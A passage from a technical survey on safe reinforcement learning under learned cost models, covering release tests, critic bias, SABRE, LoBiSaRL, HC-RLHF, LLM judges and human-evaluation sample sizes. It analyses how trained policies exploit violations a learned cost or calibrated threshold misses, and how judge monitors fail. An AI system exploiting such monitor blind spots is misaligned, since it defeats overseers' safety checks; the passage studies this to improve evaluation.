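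*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies such a test to language models. After training, it computes the learned cost of responses to prompts kept aside for the purpose, and accepts the model only if an upper confidence limit on the mean stays within the threshold:

$$\bar Z+\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}.$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation, $n$ the number of samples, $\delta$ the accepted chance of error, and $t$ a value from Student's distribution. The test bounds the mean *learned* cost. A robot policy with 29 unsafe steps per episode has a learned cost of 24.2 under the cost model that misses 20 per cent of them. With 10,000 test episodes, a standard deviation of 20 and $\delta=0.05$, the upper limit is about 24.5, so the policy passes a budget of 25. This result is correct for the learned cost, and more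 episodes would only strengthen the evidence for it.

The cost critic is another source of error, and it tends to err in the dangerous direction by underestimating future cost. Suppose two actions both lead to a true future cost of 1, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but if the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 0.8 three times out of four and averages 0.9. The critic then uses such estimates as targets for earlier states, so the bias builds up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bias of 0.005 at each step can grow to 0.5.

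In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in two established algorithms, including the damped Lagrangian method by Stooke and colleagues. They compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. In every environment shown, the critics underestimated the cost during training, even though the true cost was available at every step. High-cost states therefore looked safer than they were, and the policies kept returning to them for the reward.

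*Off-policy* algorithms, which reuse data from earlier policies, are more prone to the problem because the critic has to estimate the cost of actions the current policy is likely to take from data in which those actions may be rare. Wu and colleagues compared the critic's estimates in a Lagrangian version of SAC with the average cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often violated its constraint. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same argument about training entirely on recorded data. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) attribute constraint violations in off-policy methods to biased cost estimates and exploration that ignores cost.

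The critic's bias compounds the cost model's. PPO-Lagrangian updates the multiplier from rollouts, so a biased critic misdirects the policy, but the multiplier still responds when the learned cost exceeds the budget. Suppose instead that an off-policy algorithm updates the multiplier from the critic's estimate, which is 10 per cent too low. The estimate reaches the budget of 25 only when the learned cost is 27.8, which corresponds to about 33.5 unsafe steps under the cost model from the first example. The policy can therefore run 34 per cent over budget, compared with 20 per cent from the cost model's error alone.

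Training can also miss its target. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that even when a constraint inferred from demonstrations matches the true one, the policy trained on it may not match the expert's. One reason is that an algorithm predicts the effect of an update from states that the *old* policy visited. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a bound that accounts for this:

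$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_C^\pi(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}D(s)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the predicted change in cost. The second is an allowance for the change in which states are visited, where $D(s)$ is the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$ and $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. If both are 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the allowance comes to about 2, which is most of a discounted budget of 2.5, so the bound is very cautious. The bound is valid for any cost function, so with a learned cost it limits the change in learned cost.

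Some guarantees cover the whole learning process. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an algorithm can, with high probability, keep the expected cost within budget in every training episode, even though the dynamics, rewards and costs are unknown at the start. The algorithm needs one policy known to be strictly safe and a problem small enough to count visits to each state-action pair. For each pair, it averages the observed costs and adds a safety margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.

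This guarantee doesn't cover unknown costs in general, because it assumes that every visit returns the true cost plus random noise that averages out to zero. A learned cost breaks this assumption. If the model marks a violation as safe, it returns 0 on every visit, and averaging can't correct the error. The safety margin for that state still shrinks to a tenth of its size after 100 times as many visits, so the more often the violation occurs, the less room the algorithm leaves for error in the cost.

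## Guarantees that allow for an uncertain cost

The safety margin that Liu and colleagues add to each average cost is an example of *pessimism*. When designers don't know a cost exactly, they can apply the budget to the highest cost that is still plausible given the data. If the true cost never exceeds this upper limit, every policy that meets the pessimistic constraint also meets the true one. The difficulty is finding an upper limit that reliably holds.

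### When the environment reports noisy costs

Liu and colleagues' algorithm works on problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes. After $N$ visits to a state and action at a given step of the episode, it uses the cost

$$\bar c(s,a)+(1+HS)\sqrt{\frac{\log(16S^2AHK/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of the observed costs and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. In the factor $1+HS$, the 1 allows for noise in the costs and $HS$ for errors in the estimated dynamics. Before each episode, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within budget. It begins with a policy already known to be safe, and explores only once that policy's pessimistic cost has fallen below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget.

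The margins can be much larger than the true costs. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about $984/\sqrt N$. It never falls below 9.8, although no true cost exceeds 1, so the algorithm would run the initial safe policy in all 10,000 episodes. Nearly all of this margin comes from the unknown dynamics. If the designers knew them, a margin of about 0.05 would be enough after 10,000 visits.

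*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) treats the cost function as known because learning it is easier than learning the dynamics. Its algorithm needs no initial safe policy, only a cost level below the budget that some policy can reach. It tightens the budget at first and relaxes it over time. This keeps the expected total excess over all episodes below a constant, but single episodes can still exceed the budget. An algorithm by Liu and colleagues works similarly when the costs are unknown. In both papers, learning the cost is easy only because the environment provides it.

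### Acting only where every classifier agrees

People usually judge whether an action is safe instead of giving it a noisy cost. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents an algorithm, SABRE, that needs only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Between episodes, a labeller judges particular actions in states that the agent has already seen, so the agent doesn't have to take an action to find out whether it is safe.

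Suppose a cleaning robot must not roll down a staircase. The designers know that moving forward is safe beyond some distance from the edge, but they don't know the distance. The labeller says that moving forward is safe at 80 centimetres and unsafe at 30. Any threshold between 30 and 80 fits these answers, so the distances in between form the *region of disagreement*, where classifiers that fit all the labels contradict one another. For now, the robot may move forward only from 80 centimetres or more. If such a move takes it to 60, it can stop there and the labeller can judge whether moving forward again would be safe. Either answer shrinks the region, and the robot doesn't have to move any closer to the edge to get it.

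SABRE extrapolates more cautiously than RLSF, because it allows an action only if every classifier that fits the labels classifies it as safe. To shrink the region where these classifiers disagree, it rewards the agent for reaching states in that region, using only policies already known to be safe, and then has the uncertain actions labelled. It updates the set of safe policies and repeats the process once for each step of an episode. It trains a policy on the task reward only after this process is complete.

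Under Bennett and colleagues' assumptions, the agent never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, the number of labels is at most about

$$A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{\text{VC}}\,\log\frac1\varepsilon\,\log\frac1\delta.$$

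Here $d_{\text{VC}}$ measures how flexible the classifiers are, $d_\theta$ measures how much classifiers close to the true one can still disagree, and $d_\Pi$ measures how many policies are needed to cover the states that safe policies visit. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $H^4/\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore triples the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least 100.

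Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small problem with four actions and five steps per episode. Over 7,000 episodes, it requested labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is roughly 70 labels if the pairs include only the actions taken, or 280 if they include every available action. The agent took no unsafe actions and ended with a return similar to that of unconstrained PPO, which took many unsafe actions.

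The guarantee depends on three assumptions: one of the candidate classifiers is exactly right, the labels contain no mistakes, and the agent has a safe policy to fall back on. A single wrong label can break it. Suppose the true safe distance is 50 centimetres, but the labeller mistakenly calls a move at 35 safe. All the remaining thresholds now lie between 30 and 35, so no remaining classifier considers 40 unsafe, and the robot will move forward at that distance without asking for a label.

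Large neural networks cause the opposite problem because they can usually fit the existing labels and still assign either label to a new state. The region of disagreement would then include almost every unlabelled state, and the robot could hardly move.

### Safe now and safe later

Staying still is a good fallback for a cleaning robot, but many systems have no such fallback. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a racing car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, one metre from a brick wall. No action is safe because the car is already in the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which it can't avoid a crash. The paper's algorithm, LoBiSaRL, therefore requires that, with high probability, *all* remaining actions in the episode are safe.

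It assumes that the chance of a "safe" label is $\sigma(f(s,a))$, where the score $f$ is a weighted sum of known features that change gradually from one state to the next. The designers also supply a conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, which limits how far the state can move in one step. Together, these assumptions limit how quickly the score can fall. In simplified notation, the agent may act only if

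$$\ell(s_t,a_t)-\kappa\,(T-t)-D_t\ge z.$$

Here $\ell$ is a lower confidence limit on the current score, $T$ is the last step, and $z$ is the required score. The score can fall by at most $\kappa$ per step under the conservative policy, and by at most a further $D_t$ in total if the agent departs from that policy.

For a 95 per cent chance of 50 safe steps in a row, each step must be safe with probability 0.999, which corresponds to a score of about 6.9. If $\kappa$ is 0.05 and 40 steps remain, the score must be at least 8.9 now, even if the agent follows the conservative policy from here on. (The paper's formula for the overall chance of failure contains $1-\mu(z)$, where $\mu$ is its name for $\sigma$. It appears to mean $\mu(z)$.)

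Labels give little information about a score as high as 6.9, because almost all of them are "safe". Under the paper's confidence formula, with a noise parameter of 0.5 and features of length 1, estimating this score to within 1 with 95 per cent confidence would take at least about 67 million labels of the same state and action. Until it has enough labels, LoBiSaRL can use a limit based on how fast the score can change. But this limit starts from the conservative policy's score in the initial state, so the designers must already know that score.

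Wachi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random grids in which the agent moved in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. It started with 10 labels and received another after every action.

| Method | Reward relative to an agent that ignores safety | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Checks only the current action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

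Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions but lowered the reward. However, the grids' safety labels came from the same kind of model that LoBiSaRL assumes.

The racing car fits the assumptions less well. The conservative policy has to limit movement from every state, including those in which the car is going too fast to stop at once, so $\kappa$ must allow for movement at top speed in every remaining step. This could rule out almost all driving. Human labelling errors would also be a problem. If evaluators wrongly call safe actions unsafe 5 per cent of the time, the chance of a "safe" label never exceeds 0.95, and no action can meet a requirement of 0.999.

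### What "confidence" means for learned constraints

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from demonstrations without labels, so two methods try to account for uncertainty in the inferred constraints. Both have a setting called a confidence level, but the term means something different in each method.

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) addresses uncertainty from randomness in the environment. It limits a measure of the distribution of total cost, such as the mean cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes, instead of the average. If nine episodes have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 100, the average is 19, which meets a budget of 25. With $\alpha=0.1$, the relevant cost is 100, and the policy fails. Because the costs are learned, neither measure counts a violation that the model marks as safe.

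Xu and Liu address errors in the cost model separately. They make several predictions with random parts of the network switched off, then subtract the average entropy of the predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. If two predictions of safety are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.37. If both are 0.5, the result is 0, because the measure only captures uncertainty that makes the predictions differ. To reduce this uncertainty, they train the cost model on extra trajectories from a generative model. They report fewer violations than earlier methods in environments with random dynamics. But the generative model is trained on the demonstrations and the agent's own behaviour, so its trajectories contain no new evidence of what the expert was avoiding.

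*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu et al., 2024) applies the confidence level $\lambda$ to the constraint itself. The goal is to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$. A neural network compares a trajectory with each demonstration and produces a safe count and an unsafe count. These counts define a Beta distribution over the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe, and the constraint uses the value that this share exceeds with probability $\lambda$.

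With counts of 8 safe and 0 unsafe, the mean of the distribution is 0.90, but at $\lambda=0.9$ the constraint uses 0.77. With 89 safe and 0 unsafe, the mean is 0.99 and the constraint uses 0.97. More demonstrations can therefore justify a looser constraint. Subramanian and colleagues also use this to decide whether they have enough demonstrations. If the policy earns too little reward at the chosen confidence level, they collect more. (A low reward could also mean that the policy trained badly.)

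However, the counts are outputs of the network, and the training objective depends on them only through the value that the constraint uses. Suppose a value of 0.8 fits the demonstrations best for some trajectory. The network can output counts that give 0.8 at $\lambda=0.9$ and different counts that give 0.8 at $\lambda=0.5$. A sufficiently flexible network could learn the same constraint at both levels, so the objective does not ensure that a constraint learned at $\lambda=0.9$ provides 90 per cent confidence.

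On a walking task with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level $\lambda$ in steps from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward. At 70 per cent, the violation rate fell below 30 per cent on four of five simulated robot tasks, and Subramanian and colleagues take this as confirming that the confidence level holds. But the confidence level concerns how often the learned constraint is strict enough, and they measured how often a policy breaks the true constraint. A 30 per cent violation rate could mean that the learned constraint was too loose in 30 per cent of training runs, or slightly too loose in all of them. Testing the claim would require learning the constraint from many separate sets of demonstrations and counting how often it is as strict as the true one.

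### HC-RLHF

HC-RLHF, the method of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, takes a simpler approach, based on the release test from the previous section. The developers set aside some of their prompts for this test. On the rest, they train a language model to maximise a learned reward while keeping a pessimistic version of the learned cost at or below a threshold $\tau$, usually 0:

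$$\text{mean cost}+K\times\text{standard deviation}\le\tau,\qquad K=\frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2\,t_n}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of responses in a training batch, $n$ is the number of prompts set aside, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are values from Student's t-distribution. The developers release the trained model if the test's upper confidence limit on the model's mean cost is also within the threshold. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and they can keep the original model.

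With 128 responses per batch, 4,000 prompts set aside and a 10 per cent chance of error, $K$ is about 0.50. The equivalent factor in the final test is 0.02. If the costs have a standard deviation of 6, training requires a mean of at most $-3.0$, while a mean of $-0.12$ would pass the test. The extra caution is useful because training compares many versions of the model on the same data, and some look safe by luck. But even with a mean of $-3.0$, 31 per cent of the costs are above 0 if they are normally distributed, so harmful responses need not be rare.

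The guarantee holds because the method releases a model whose true mean learned cost exceeds the threshold only if the upper limit on that mean is too low, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The limit relies on the sample mean being roughly normal, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts unless a few extreme costs dominate. For costs with a known range, the paper offers an alternative limit that doesn't need normality. The guarantee also requires future prompts to resemble those set aside, and it applies to only one test. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, and each unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe models passes is about 65 per cent.

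The researchers trained three small language models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) on the kind of preference data used for Safe RLHF. According to the learned cost, 97 to 99 per cent of the responses from the HC-RLHF models were safe. They also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini compare these responses with those of models trained with Safe RLHF. The table gives the results for 100 test prompts. For the smallest model, the researchers report a similar trend but give no figures.

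| Model | More helpful: HC-RLHF / tie / Safe RLHF | Less harmful: HC-RLHF / tie / Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55 / 15 / 30 | 46 / 25 / 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 / 14 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |

HC-RLHF's lead on helpfulness is clear, but its lead on harmlessness is less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, chance would produce leads this large about 6 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively.

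To check the guarantee, the researchers repeated the procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta=0.1$. No run released a model over the threshold. Zero failures in 30 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9.5 per cent, so the result only just supports the promised limit of 10 per cent. Every trained model also passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe ones. The researchers also tried thresholds of 0, $-4$, $-7$, $-9$ and $-12$ with Llama-3.2-3B, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at $-9$ and $-12$.

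### A threshold without a fixed meaning

These safety results all rely on the learned cost, except for GPT-4o mini's verdicts, which compare two models but don't measure how often either is harmful. Even a perfect result therefore doesn't show that people would find the responses harmless.

The threshold makes this problem worse. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so the loss doesn't set the zero point. If every cost rose by 5, the loss would stay the same, but a language model with a mean cost of $-3$ would no longer pass a threshold of 0. The same is true of stricter thresholds such as $-12$, which also depend on where zero is.

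The cost network's initial values and any regularisation most likely determine where 0 lies, and they would tend to keep the costs of the training responses centred near 0. A negative cost would then mean that a response is less harmful than a typical training response. This is a low standard if the training data contain many harmful responses, as Safe RLHF's did in its first round.

### Adding human labels

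Putting Safe RLHF's labels back into the loss would make the threshold meaningful, but the guarantee would still apply to a learned cost. For it to cover harm as judged by humans, people have to label the final model's responses to the held-out prompts. Developers can then apply the same kind of test to these labels (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) to limit the share of responses that people would call harmful. They would use the cost model only for training.

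Labelling a random part of the responses may be enough. Let $\hat p_i$ be the learned probability that people would call response $i$ harmful and $h_i$ the human label. With $n$ responses, $m$ of them labelled, the estimated share of harmful responses is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i+\frac1m\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\big(h_i-\hat p_i\big).$$

The second sum estimates the gap between true and learned cost. If the cost model predicts 3.0 per cent overall but underestimates the labelled responses by 1.2 percentage points on average, the corrected estimate is 4.2 per cent. The upper limit must allow for sampling error in both sums. The method reduces the number of labels needed only if the differences $h_i-\hat p_i$ vary less than the labels.

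*Conformal calibration* uses human labels to choose the threshold on individual responses. Developers collect responses that people have labelled harmful and rank them by learned cost. With 99 such responses, they can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest cost and block every response at or above it. A new harmful response from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below the threshold and becoming a missed violation.

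The 5 per cent guarantee holds however bad the cost model is and wherever it puts 0, because only the ranking of responses matters. If people disagree about which responses are harmful, the 5 per cent refers to the verdicts of the labellers used for calibration. A bad model can cause many false alarms, since the fifth-lowest cost among harmful responses may be below the cost of most harmless ones. The labels can also be expensive. If 2 per cent of responses are harmful, finding 99 harmful ones takes about 4,950 labels. For a robot, the developers would have to calibrate on whole episodes, because steps in the same episode depend on one another.

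The new responses must come from the same population as those used for calibration, so the method suits a finished model better than one still in training. If developers train the policy against the calibrated threshold, the policy will tend towards harmful responses that score just below the threshold. The 5 per cent limit then no longer applies, and the developers need labels for the new policy's responses.

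## Checking a policy when no one holds the true cost

Corrected averages and calibrated thresholds both require people to label what the finished policy does. Few research papers include this labeling. Researchers usually test in a simulator that has a cost function and hide the function from the learner. They use it both to generate the labels that people would otherwise supply and to grade the policy.

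### The hidden simulator cost

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF this way. Li and colleagues tested PbCRL the same way, arguing that the practice is established, that it makes results reproducible, and that querying people in real time would be prohibitively expensive.

The practice keeps labelling error out of the score and lets researchers inspect the learned cost directly. Chirra and colleagues plotted the learned cost against the true cost. It matched closely on Point Goal, where every step had a label, and slightly overestimated the true cost on Point Circle, where each label covered a whole episode.

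A good result shows that a method can recover the simulator's cost function, but not that this function is correct. Suppose a simulator assigns a cost to contact but none to near misses. The labels then don't penalize near misses, and neither do the learned cost or the final grade. A car that passes five centimetres from pedestrians gets a perfect score, even though this is dangerous.

People's labels may also not match any function the simulator computes. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a study of rewards rather than costs, eight participants rated recorded trajectory segments. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, unlike simulated raters, whose ratings depend on the return. Some of these differences may be noise, but others may reflect things the participants cared about that the return doesn't measure. The usual robustness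 test, which flips a random share of a script's labels, imitates only the noise.

### Tests with real people

The driving study by Gong and colleagues comes closest to a complete test without a true cost, since people both supplied the training labels and judged the final policies. The researchers collected each kind of judgement in a separate pass and shuffled the recordings to keep one kind from influencing another. The judges rated 85 per cent of PreSa's trajectories as safe, but there were only 60 trajectories, so the 95 per cent interval is about 74 to 92 per cent. That interval is too narrow because it treats the trajectories as independent, although they came from only three training runs per task.

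In the human study by Low and colleagues, the annotator judged whether a simulated robot fell over, which a program could have checked. The study tests whether a method can learn from a person's labels, but not whether it can learn a requirement that only people can judge.

Letting people skip unclear cases also affects an evaluation. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a real user labelled 50-step driving segments for ReQueST, the method in which people judge imagined behaviour. The user could skip a query if the picture was unclear, for example because the world model had produced artefacts. Skipping is sensible during training, but in an evaluation it makes the share of unsafe episodes uncertain. If people watch 1,000 episodes, mark 10 as unsafe and skip 50, that share could be anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent.

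*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the feedback people gave a robot co-worker unprompted with the feedback they gave when the system asked. People gave less unprompted feedback, but it was more sensitive to physical safety violations. The prompted feedback missed both these violations and people's sense of being unsafe. Graders should therefore be able to report a problem at any moment, and a lack of reports should be treated as a "safe" label only if they were watching the whole time.

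### Why the training cost can't grade the policy

Grading a policy with the learned cost is circular, even when designers have no simulator cost or human graders to use instead. Training has already pushed the policy towards behaviour that scores well on that cost, including any high-reward violations that the cost misses. Running more episodes estimates the learned cost more precisely but doesn't reveal those violations, and HC-RLHF's safety test has the same limitation.

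A second cost model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Say the final policy commits 50 violations that the first model misses. A second model that misses 20 per cent of violations, independently of the first, would find about 40 of them. But if it learned from the same labels, it might miss 45 of them and find only 5. The second model should therefore be trained on labels from different people, and preferably on different behaviour.

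The language-model experiment by Li and colleagues lets readers compare a learned cost with an outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored all the trained models with the same cost model.

| Training method | Mean learned cost | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLSF | 1.10 | 54.2% |
| PPO without a constraint | −0.57 | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −2.97 | 76.5% |
| PbCRL | −3.03 | 82.1% |

The two measures rank the methods in the same order, which is some evidence that the learned cost tracks harm, but they differ on how far apart the methods are. The cost falls by 2.40 from PPO to Safe RLHF, and the win rate rises by 16 points. From Safe RLHF to PbCRL, the cost falls by only 0.06, yet the win rate still rises by almost 6 points. Neither measure gives the share of responses that people would call harmful.

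### Language models as judges

Studies of language models grade harmlessness with a separate cost model, human raters or, increasingly, another language model that follows written instructions. To check such a judge, researchers have people label some of the same responses. Plain agreement, like accuracy, is a poor measure when harm is rare, so many papers report *Cohen's kappa*,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

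where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller says "unsafe". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Recent studies report encouraging agreement between judges and people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with six annotators on 86.7 per cent of labels ($\kappa=0.71$), and the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9 per cent ($\kappa=0.76$). *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa between judges and people of 0.71 on the reasoning of language models and 0.74 on their final responses, at least as high as the kappa between people. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.82 for the behaviour of two AI agents, but with only 25 cases each. If about half the cases were unsafe, a single verdict changes kappa by about 0.08, so the two values are practically the same.

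Other judges do much worse. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) had three language models of 4 to 27 billion parameters label about 280,000 responses. All three agreed on about 22 per cent, and pairs of them agreed on 36 to 53 per cent. If every question had two possible labels, three judges choosing at random with equal odds would all agree 25 per cent of the time, and any two would agree 50 per cent of the time. The paper's main results use the majority verdict. With two labels, three judges always produce a majority, even when their verdicts are close to random.

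Two judges can also report nearly the same rate of harm while disagreeing about which responses are harmful. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one judge marked 21 of 250 responses as unsafe and another marked 19, with 95.2 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.67. These figures imply that both judges marked the same 14 responses and only one judge marked another 12. The paper takes the similar totals as evidence that its overall rates don't depend on one judge's calibration. This is reasonable, but a designer who wants to know which prompts cause harm would get conflicting answers for almost half of the 26 responses that at least one judge marked.

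The same paper reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and a human annotator. The 185 responses in that check deliberately included many unsafe ones, and *Chain of Risk* also used a balanced sample. Such samples are efficient for finding errors, but the agreement may not carry over to ordinary use. A judge that misses 10 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones has a kappa of 0.80 on a balanced sample. Among 1,000 responses of which 20 are harmful, the same judge flags 18 harmful and 98 harmless ones. Its kappa is then 0.24, and the reported harm rate is 11.6 per cent instead of 2. If further training halved the true rate, the reported rate would fall only to 10.8 per cent.

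Overall agreement can also hide weak areas. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Such a judge would overrate the safety of a policy that has learned to avoid violence but still gives reckless financial advice. Researchers should therefore check agreement separately for each kind of harm, using responses from the final policy.

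### How many episodes people have to watch

People can avoid the judge's errors by watching the policy themselves. If a policy violates the requirement in a share $p$ of its episodes, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.01$ and $n=300$, this is 4.9 per cent, so 300 episodes without a violation show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level is about $3/n$, so showing that fewer than 1 episode in 10,000 contains a violation takes about 30,000 episodes without one. At one minute per episode, that is 500 hours of watching.

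The next table gives the approximate number of episodes needed if the graders see one or two violations instead of none.

| Rate to rule out | No violations seen | One seen | Two seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Testers have to fix the number of episodes in advance. If they start again after every violation until they get 300 clean episodes in a row, almost any policy will eventually pass. The episodes must also resemble those the policy will meet in use, and the graders must notice the violations. If the graders miss one in five, testers need 375 clean episodes instead of 300 to establish the same limit.

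This calculation concerns the share of episodes with any violation, while a CMDP limits the average cost. Checking the share is sometimes an easier way to test the limit. If each episode has 1,000 steps and no step can cost more than 1, a violation rate below 2.5 per cent keeps the average cost below 25, and 120 episodes without a violation are enough to show this. But a policy trained with a budget of 25 will normally use most of it, so episodes without a violation will be rare. The graders then have to count unsafe steps and estimate the average cost.

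### Correcting a cheap model with a few human labels

A cost model or a language-model judge can score many more episodes than people can watch. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine the model's scores with human labels to compute valid confidence intervals, without any assumption about the model. A more accurate model gives narrower intervals, but the intervals are still valid if the model is inaccurate.

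Let $\hat C_i$ be the model's cost for episode $i$ and $C_i$ the cost according to people. With $U$ unlabelled episodes and $L$ randomly chosen labelled ones, the estimate is

$$\frac{w}{U}\sum_{i\ \text{unlabelled}}\hat C_i+\frac1L\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\big(C_i-w\,\hat C_i\big).$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. At $w=0$ the estimate uses only human labels, and at $w=1$ it is the model's average plus its mean error on the labelled episodes, as in the correction for harmful responses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $w$, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable $w$ keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone.

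Suppose a robot's budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode. The model scores 10,000 episodes of the final policy at an average of 22.0. People then count the unsafe steps in 200 more episodes chosen at random and get an average of 26.0. The model's average on those same 200 episodes is 21.5, so it undercounts by an average of 4.5 steps. With $w=1$, the corrected estimate is $22.0+4.5=26.5$, which is over budget.

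The gain is in precision. If the human counts have a standard deviation of 20, the labels alone give a 95 per cent interval of about 23.2 to 28.8, which doesn't settle whether the policy is within budget. The differences between human and model counts vary less. If their standard deviation is 8 and that of the model's scores is 18, the corrected estimate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{18^2}{10{,}000}+\frac{8^2}{200}}\approx0.59,$$

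and an interval of 25.3 to 27.7. The policy is over budget. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take over 1,100 labelled episodes.

With many more unlabelled episodes than labelled ones, the best weight reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$ of its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's costs and people's. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81 per cent of the variance, but one of 0.3 removes 9 per cent. The learned cost used in training can serve as the model without making the evaluation circular, because the human labels correct its bias. But it may not save many labels, because the policy has learned to avoid the violations that the learned cost detects, and the violations it misses don't correlate with its scores. The labels used for the correction must not have been used to train the model, or its error on them will look too small.

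### Why flagged episodes aren't enough

The labelled episodes have to be a random sample. If people review only the episodes that the model flags, they avoid watching many safe episodes but cannot find the violations that the model misses. Suppose 200 of 10,000 episodes contain a violation, and the model flags 150 episodes, 120 of them correctly. Reviewers who check only those 150 would conclude that the violation rate is 1.2 per cent, when it is 2 per cent. They would see that four out of five flags are correct, but not that the model missed 80 violations in the other 9,850 episodes.

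To find violations in the unflagged episodes, the reviewers also have to watch a random sample of them. If they watch 500 and find 4 violations, they can estimate that about 79 of the 9,850 unflagged episodes contain one. Adding the 120 confirmed violations gives a total of 199. The uncertainty is large, because 4 violations in 500 are consistent with anything from about 20 to 200 missed ones, which puts the overall rate between 1.4 and 3.2 per cent.

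A good model can't remove this difficulty for very rare violations. If the reviewers find nothing in 500 unflagged episodes, the usual standard error for the number of missed violations is zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. By the $3/n$ rule, the rate among the unflagged episodes could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 59 missed violations. Showing that fewer than 1 unflagged episode in 10,000 contains a missed violation again takes about 30,000 labelled episodes.

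### Using logged data from another policy

Sometimes running the new policy at all is too dangerous, and the designers have only recordings of an older one. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to correct for the difference between the two policies' behaviour. Its simplest form, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce. With $n$ recorded episodes and $\pi_b$ for the old policy, the estimated cost is

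$$\hat J_C(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]C_i,$$

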